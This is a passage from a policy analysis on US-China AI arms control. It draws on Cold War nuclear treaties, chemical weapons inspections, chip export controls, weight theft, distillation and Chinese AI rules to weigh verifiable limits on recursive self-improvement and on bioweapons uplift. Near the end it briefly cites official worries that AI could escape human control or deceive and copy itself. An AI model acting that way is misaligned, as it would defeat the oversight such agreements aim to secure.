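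The limits covered launchers but not warheads, partly because satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The United States had also been testing missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, shows that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, left warheads out in part to keep the American lead in this technology. By an official American count, the 1,710 American missiles allowed under the deal accounted for about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side.

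The lead did not last, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A cap on training compute could likewise push developers to improve their algorithms instead.

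The two sides also disagreed over definitions. They agreed that a modernised silo could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but not on what made a missile "heavy". The American delegation announced its own definition, but the Soviet Union never accepted it and later deployed a missile much larger than the one it replaced. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that Moscow had kept such terms vague to protect missiles it was developing. A waiting period for new AI models would be open to the same kind of dispute.

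Satellites did detect violations that were visible from space. In 1983 they spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

The Soviet Union had good reasons to sign the 1972 SALT agreements, which gave it recognition as America's equal, a limit on American missile defences and higher ceilings on offensive missiles than the United States received. The United States gave up little in return. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American talking points reproduced on a private website, advises officials to stress that the agreements affected no American offensive programme then under way.

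### Inspectors at missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. According to the non-profit NTI, the treaty introduced extensive data exchanges and on-site inspections for the first time. Inspectors checked bases, watched the destruction of missiles and kept a permanent post outside one factory in each country.

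NATO had put pressure on Moscow to negotiate, but pressure alone was not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the alliance decided in 1979 to deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe while offering talks, because it doubted that Moscow would bargain away its new SS-20 missiles unless the Soviet Union faced a similar threat. Soviet negotiators walked out when the American missiles began arriving in 1983, and the two sides reached agreement only after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the cost of the Cold War, took power.

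The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, a few years later. Russia allegedly disguised the work by running two kinds of flight test. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

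American officials noticed suspicious activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in 2014. According to the State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, although American officials raised the issue more than 30 times at all levels. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said it could not fly 500 kilometres. In January 2019 it offered to put the missile on display. The United States refused because a static display would not show the missile's range, and demanded that Russia destroy it.

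Russia also claimed that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, was building missiles of this kind.

Outsiders cannot fully check the American case against Russia because much of the evidence is secret. But if the case is right, Russia broke the treaty only after inspections had stopped, and the United States took years to establish what Russia was doing using satellites and other intelligence.

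### Measuring nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare each plant's accounts with the material they find there, but they cannot measure that material exactly. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would leave 80 kilograms in doubt, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

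Iraq showed the main weakness of this method. It had joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was in place. But Iraq spent most of the 1980s secretly building equipment to enrich uranium, some of it at the same nuclear complex the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had no right to enter other buildings. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

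In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in response. Members that accept it declare far more, including uranium mines, research and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries now apply it, but Iran stopped in 2021.

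The IAEA did better in North Korea, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not supply power reactors otherwise. North Korea delayed inspections until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, the IAEA's laboratory analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times, so it had probably produced more than it admitted.

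Quick detection did not stop North Korea from getting a nuclear bomb. Inspectors soon found a discrepancy in its declaration of nuclear material, but it refused them access to two sites that might have settled the matter, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States kept it in for another decade, but it left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

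### Inspecting the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have and accept inspections of ordinary chemical plants, with tighter rules for the most dangerous substances. By July 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons. American chemical companies, unlike the drug companies, supported inspections and helped design them.

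Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country. The accused government has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. But no government has ever asked for one. An accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might expose an intelligence source or provoke a demand in return. The accused government can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which is long enough to remove a small laboratory or wipe a computer. An AI agreement should therefore rely mainly on routine or random visits, which do not require one government to accuse another.

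Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid an American attack, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships took them away for destruction. But investigators found that Syrian government forces used sarin again in 2017, so Syria must have kept or remade some sarin. Joining the treaty still removed most of the arsenal, even though the Assad government cheated.

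Russia's alleged violation involves much smaller quantities. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

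Novichoks had always been illegal as weapons, but they were missing from the lists of chemicals that inspectors look for. Treaty members added them only in 2019, although a Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed their existence in 1992. Lists of dangerous AI capabilities or training methods would go out of date much faster.

### What exposed the violations

| Violation | Began | Exposed | How |
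|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | About 1980 | 1983 | Satellites |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in war and forced inspections |
| North Korean plutonium | About 1989 | 1992 | Routine inspectors' samples |
| Russian 9M729 missile (alleged) | Mid-2000s | Suspected by 2008, public in 2014 | American intelligence |
| Syrian sarin | 2013, if Syria kept it back | 2017 | A sarin attack |
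| Russian Novichok (alleged) | Unknown | 2018 | A poisoning |

Routine inspections exposed only one of these six violations. Each violation with a known start date went on for about three years or more before outsiders confirmed it. We can't tell from this list how much cheating inspections deterred or how much went undetected. An agreement on RSI would need much faster detection, because the best Chinese models are only about six months behind the best American ones.

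### China's record and the end of New START

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and spent years denouncing the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a device to protect American and Soviet dominance. It joined only in 1992, as one of the five permitted nuclear powers. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold magnets for uranium centrifuges to a Pakistani laboratory that the IAEA did not inspect. After American protests, China promised in 1996 not to help uninspected nuclear facilities. It later became the first of the five nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that China offers.

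China was a founding member of the chemical convention. It declared its former weapons plants and has accepted many inspections of its industry. In compliance reports, the United States has questioned some of China's research on toxins and drugs that could incapacitate people, but no public evidence of a secret arsenal has emerged. China has been less willing to see other countries punished. It voted against letting the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks and against suspending Syria's voting rights.

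China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Beijing has long said that the other two must make deep cuts first. It held one round of nuclear arms talks with the Biden administration, in November 2023, and suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could likewise suspend an AI agreement over an unrelated dispute.

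China's refusal has also affected American policy towards Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year, but the inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a while. According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington showed no interest because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China expanded its own.

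Accounts differ on whether the two countries agreed to any restraint after that. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. Kommersant writes that there were no arrangements, even unofficial ones.

At their Shenzhen summit in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

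The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's published statement left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts. The same morning, Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. Trump's remark was offhand, and neither it nor Xi's omission proves that China has changed its position. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year about an American allegation that China has resumed nuclear testing.

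China has joined bans that cover everyone, or that give it the same privileges as the other great powers. It has refused numerical limits while it is behind. Based on that record, China is more likely to sign a ban on AI help with bioweapons than a limit on the speed of AI research.

### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

**Countable objects.** Inspectors can count chips much as they count fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, though less reliably. Model weights and algorithms are information, which can be copied without removing the original. An inventory that could reveal stolen plutonium would therefore not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights.

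Few factories can make advanced chips and few countries can enrich uranium, so governments can control both at the source. But while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability, so a limit on chips would have to become stricter every year.

A country has to test a long-range missile in flight before it can rely on it, and other countries can watch, although Russia allegedly disguised its tests for years. AI tests are harder to observe because a developer can run them inside a building without anyone outside noticing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent test that can reliably detect harmful behaviour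 before it happens.

**Slow breakout.** A government usually needs years to develop and deploy a new missile or build a secret enrichment plant, so others have a chance to respond even if they discover the work late. An AI developer that already has the chips could break a limit by starting a new training run or giving its research agents more computing power. The whole violation might take weeks or months.

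The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits when their nuclear forces were roughly equal. Each could already destroy the other, so a few more missiles made little difference. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that more weapons no longer necessarily brought more usable political strength, though he also boasted of the American lead in warheads. By contrast, many people in Washington and Beijing believe a lead in AI could be decisive.

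Whether China is near parity in AI depends on the measure. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, close to its advantage of roughly eight to one in nuclear warheads. If Beijing judges by compute, it will probably refuse limits on AI for the same reason it refused limits on nuclear weapons. But China's best models are only months behind the best American ones, so Beijing might see itself as nearly equal and accept a limit that did not make the gap in chips permanent.

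Judged on these five features, the nuclear analogy is useful for tracking chips and finding large data centres. It is poor for monitoring the research that improves AI, which a limit on RSI most needs to cover. This weakness matters less for a limit on uplift, because testers can query released models directly.

### Whether to follow the nuclear example

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) defends the comparison between the two fields. Inspectors in both have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-funded cheats and account for civilian-use items across a whole country. The paper predicted that governments would be less willing to pay for checks on AI, which they then treated as a fairly low priority, but said this might change as the danger became more pressing. That has begun to change since Claude Mythos Preview appeared.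 The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm over the model in Washington and Beijing prompted discussions about reviving AI talks between them.

The National Institute for Public Policy draws the opposite conclusion from the Soviet record. In July 2026 it argued that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply. This difference in enforcement is real, and the Soviet Union exploited it under the Biological Weapons Convention. But the Soviet government also destroyed more than 1,800 missiles in front of American inspectors. The objection is therefore strong against an agreement that nobody can check, but good inspections would make it much weaker.

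Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese suspect a trap whenever the United States proposes limits. Each side expects the other to use an agreement to gain an advantage.

Some critics would follow only the less ambitious parts of the Cold War example. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends that the two governments talk but avoid binding commitments, and cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the current American and Chinese steps on AI as confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce misunderstandings and do not limit what either side can build. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* accepts that bitter rivals can make deals, as the superpowers did, but rejects the narrow approach,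 arguing that AI will require a much broader improvement in relations.

Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security company Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that an AI treaty is a "non-starter" because ratification would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He also said that the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped. His point about verification is strong, but an agreement can avoid the Senate's treaty vote, as the Interim Agreement did. Nixon submitted it to both houses of Congress, which approved it by ordinary majorities within about four months of its signing.

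## Export controls and supplier groups

A supplier group is a set of countries that make sensitive goods and coordinate their exports to keep those goods from certain buyers. Unlike a treaty, it does not require the consent of the governments it restricts.

Members of a supplier group agree on a list of items, and each makes its own companies apply for a licence to export them. A government that refuses a licence tells the other members. Suppose Germany refuses a licence to sell a 500-litre fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria, to a suspicious laboratory. Under the rules of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, Japan would consult Germany before approving the same sale. No inspectors check the members, and the rules are not legally binding. The buying countries have no say in the rules and so have promised nothing, and they can try to make the goods themselves.

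| Group | Started | Covers | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949, ended 1994 | Arms and strategic technology | Target, as the Soviet Union | Target |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment | Founding member | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological items | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Member since 1995 | Outside, applied in 2004 |
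| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | Founding member | Outside |

CoCom, the Western embargo of the Cold War, was the strictest of these because any member could veto another's request for an exception. Even so, a Japanese and a Norwegian company violated it in the early 1980s by selling the Soviet Union machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sale only from a letter written in 1985 by a former employee of a trading company involved in it.

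The later groups admitted some former targets, with mixed results. Russia had to give up a plan to transfer rocket-engine technology to India before it could join the missile group. But all these groups work by consensus, so each new member gets a veto. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has reportedly blocked many additions to the Wassenaar list, and the United States and its allies have adopted matching controls on some new technologies without Russia.

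### How China came to adopt other countries' lists

China spent years criticising supplier groups as clubs of rich countries, then copied many of their rules. Its 2002 export regulations on missile technology, chemicals and biological items had lists close to those of the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, although it belonged to neither.

China usually got something in return for promising to limit its exports. In 1997 it promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran, and the United States then let American companies sell China reactors under an agreement that Congress had held up since 1985. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and the United States agreed to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. China took almost two more years to publish its list of missile-related goods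 subject to export controls.

China's compliance was patchy. According to the United States, China sent Pakistan M-11 missiles or their parts in the early 1990s, despite promising in 1992 to follow the missile group's guidelines. After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China built at least four more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept the inspections of all its nuclear sites that the group requires of buyers. China argued that an older agreement covered the reactors. Later American complaints mostly concern companies selling parts and materials. In 2014, American prosecutors charged the businessman Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, over a network that allegedly supplied Iran's missile programme. China objected to the American sanctions and did not hand him over.

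An authoritarian government can therefore adopt rules it did not write, but this record is better evidence of China's willingness to pass such rules than of how hard it will work to enforce them on profitable companies. The difference matters for a ban on AI help with bioweapons because the companies that would have to comply are among China's most successful.

### American chip controls in December 2026

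The controls on AI chips resemble CoCom more than the groups that followed it, because they target a named rival. The United States restricts chips, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict some of the machines that make them, but there is no formal group.

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump allowed approved buyers there to purchase Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. Under the policy described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), a seller must show that the sale will not reduce production capacity for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half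 the number that go to American users. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models the buyer trains.

Sellers asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China in the six months to May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent got approval for all 150,000 of its chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

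Few of the H200 chips reached mainland China. In July a senior American official spoke of "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This time Beijing was the obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China admitted the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, in August under its own import licences. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

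About 600,000 H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of this generation of chips for the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia had presumably not counted most of them as sold. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why. The licensing policy remains in place.

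Until recently, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits this. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence, because Washington thinks chips sold there are more likely to be passed on. American companies operating in those countries can file monthly reports instead.

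Suppliers cannot choose not to ask questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" under the rule includes awareness of a high probability, and that a data centre's refusal to identify its customers counts as a warning sign.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If 750 chips each ran at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in about 224 days. A company willing to wait that long could still train a model of that size on unlicensed rented chips, but it could not keep up with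 the most advanced models that way.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no loss, because other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025 is uncertain, but individual cases also point to large-scale smuggling. Tom's Hardware reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* that investigators recently found Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that American officials are also looking at Megaspeed, a company that reportedly arranged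 to buy $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

Punishment for export violations comes slowly. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for shipping machines to a blacklisted Chinese customer through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. A fine of that size would deter a seller whose profit was half the value of the goods if the chance of getting caught were at least 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20 percent. But a shell company that closes after one delivery may never pay a fine.

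### China's own controls

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need. In 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, along with antimony. It suspended that ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. That month the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also suspended, for a year, a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

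On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of dual-use export controls, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Because the extension is short, China can still threaten to restore the controls while the two governments argue about chips.

China is also moving to restrict exports of AI itself. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes a proposal from October that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. It would ban the export of AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and require licences for some tools that find software vulnerabilities. The scope is still unsettled, including which activities exporters must register, so it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights would count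 as an export.

The two governments could build on this proposal. Each could add AI models that exceed an agreed level of biological danger to its own export control list and tell the other when it refuses an export. Neither would have to sign a treaty or join the other's supplier group.

### Whether the controls help or hinder an agreement

Supporters say that the controls preserve an American lead, which allows more time for safety work and gives Washington bargaining power. Amodei calls them a "major contributor" to the lead. The figures on licence applications support his claim with respect to computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that China can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s. Sellers wanted to ship 3.4 million H200s, which perform about as many operations a second as H100s, so the shipments would have increased that total by nearly three quarters. Beijing would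 probably have kept some of the chips out, but demand was clearly much larger than supply.

The effect on models is much weaker, since a sevenfold American advantage in computing power comes with a lead of only about six months.

The United States has some leverage over China, but has so far used it for purposes other than limiting AI. In deals in 1997 and 2000, China changed its export policy in return for American technology. The truce of November 2025 shows that each side will still suspend controls if the other does. When Trump reopened H200 sales a month later, however, the United States asked for 25 percent of the revenue and got no limit on AI in return.

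Opponents say the controls convince Beijing that American talk of AI safety is an excuse for containment. Chinese officials do treat the controls as containment. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that after the November rule, the foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion and of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. The rule gives them grounds, since one of its stated aims is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy under President Biden, thinks controversy over Nvidia's former chief executive prompted the rule. If he is right, safety had little to do with the timing.

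China stayed in contact with the United States, however. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also called for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi met Trump on the day the rule took effect, and China extended its suspension of the mineral controls five days later. This is decent evidence that chip controls do not prevent talks, but not that China would accept a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI) while the controls remain, which would be a much larger concession than attending a meeting.

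Opponents also argue that the controls push China to build chips that foreigners cannot track. China was already trying to build its own chips before the controls, and set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. Beijing also held back H200s that Washington was willing to sell, so lifting the controls would not end that effort. But the controls made the need for domestic chips more urgent, and James reports that Chinese chips are taking over the home market. Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's. For now, smuggling probably harms verification more than Huawei does, because smuggled chips have false paper trails and owners with a reason to hide them, while licensed chips at least have known buyers.

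### Trading chips for verified limits

The threat of losing American chips could deter China from breaking an agreement, but only if China is receiving them. In the earlier example of a mild RSI limit, a government gains 2 by secretly skipping a 60-day wait. If China already gets almost no American chips, the United States can take little away, and the loss from getting caught might be only 1. The chance of detection would then have to be at least 2/(2 + 1), or 67 percent, to deter cheating. If China were receiving chips worth another 4, the loss would be 5 and the threshold would fall to 29 percent. A complete embargo is therefore a poor way to enforce an agreement, although the prospect of ending one could help persuade China to join.

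Renting chips to China would make an agreement easier to monitor and enforce than selling them would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on H200 sales are hard to audit and enforce after delivery. A buyer that breaks an agreement also keeps the chips, whereas a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer the same day. Inspectors could also install power meters and network recorders there without entering China.

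The November rule would make such a trade possible because the Commerce Department reviews licences for large rentals case by case. It could approve licences for data centres that accept monitoring and for Chinese companies that keep to the agreed limits. The Chinese government would have to tolerate foreign checks on its companies' work, and it might instead prefer slower progress using Huawei chips at home. American companies would have to accept comparable monitoring, or Beijing would see the offer as another form of control.

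American politics may be a bigger obstacle. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that majorities of both parties in Congress probably support stronger controls, and that such controls would help Washington negotiate a treaty. But they might make a treaty harder to negotiate if Congress wrote them into law without letting the president relax them, because he could not then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions. Amodei wants to keep the controls whatever China agrees to, which raises the same problem.

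The United States has already given up some leverage over the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 it let the Emirati government and certain companies there receive AI chips without individual licences, partly in recognition of Emirati military support. It can reverse that decision, but it can no longer attach a new condition to each shipment.

### Stolen weights and distillation

Chip controls do not stop anyone from copying a finished model. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in just over two hours. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but he gives no evidence, and no such theft is publicly known.

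A successful theft would immediately end the lead in models and remove the time Amodei wants for safety work, but the lead in chips would remain. A thief with a seventh of the computing power could run far fewer copies of the stolen model as research agents, so theft would make additional chips more valuable to China. The damage to a bioweapons ban could be worse, because a thief could run the model without its filters, and one further leak would make it public.

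Distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers, is slower but doesn't require a break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for normal use. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its figures. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation halves the American lead, it also halves the time that chip controls are supposed to provide.

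A speed limit on RSI could make this worse. Under Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, an American company could sell a new model to the public before its own researchers could use it for research. A Chinese company could spend that time training on the model's answers. An agreement would therefore have to apply the same wait to training on a rival's new model.

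## What China has said and what it has agreed with the United States

A ban on AI help with bioweapons or a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement (RSI) would need China's agreement, unlike export controls, which the United States can impose without it. Chinese leaders say that AI carries serious risks and must stay under human control, but they have not called for slower development.

### How Beijing describes the danger

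In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China, Russia and more than 25 other countries agreed to found that month. Most news reports focused on his praise for openness, which many took to mean the open-weight models that Chinese companies give away. The Center for American Progress thinks more attention should have gone to his second point, that countries should take AI's risks seriously and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Some experts took his remarks as a hint that Beijing might restrict open-weight models if they caused security problems.

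Xi also wants China to help poorer countries build their own AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him saying in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". A strict limit on uplift would make this harder, because free model weights are a large part of what China has to offer. A limit at CB-2 would conflict little with this goal for now.

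Xi's phrase "human control" fits some limits on RSI better than others. A rule that a named person must approve each new model before it trains its successor would follow the phrase almost literally. A waiting period would go beyond it, since a company can develop models quickly even if a manager approves every step. In September, China's foreign ministry rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown.

Around the start of that month, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. The Center for American Progress quotes a translation. The first condition was that the two countries separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States prove that any rules bind its own companies equally. The post attacked Anthropic by name and suggested that Washington investigate American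 companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. There was also a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

A ban on AI help with bioweapons would easily meet the first condition, because no company competes to sell that help. RSI is both a security threat and central to the competition, so the two governments could argue for years about which to treat it as. RSI meets the second condition more easily than it seems to, because American companies seem to have automated more of their research than Chinese ones, and an equal speed limit would therefore hold the American companies back first.

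The Center for American Progress believes the United States has already done most of what the second condition requires. Several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier developers. That assessment is generous, because the audits do not start until January 2028 and the federal rules for frontier models are secret.

Liu Chong, who works at a think tank attached to China's Ministry of State Security, would rather start with shared terms for describing risks than with fixed red lines. One practical reason is that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a Chinese text about the *anquan* risks of AI may cover a model that escapes its developer, a terrorist using a chatbot and a foreign company that collects data on Chinese users. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that "loss of control" also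 has many definitions in China. But shared terms restrict nothing by themselves, and a bioweapons ban would eventually need a red line that testers could measure.

### What Chinese rules require of developers

China already has a system for testing AI services before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to prepare. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.

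These questions must cover discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". The standard mentions biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies and modifies itself, only as risks that companies should watch.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 and expanded in September 2025, covers both dangers more fully. It warns that AI could help people without expert training obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that AI could escape human control. But it is guidance and carries no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, went further in July 2025 by proposing thresholds for biological misuse and loss of control, which are also voluntary.

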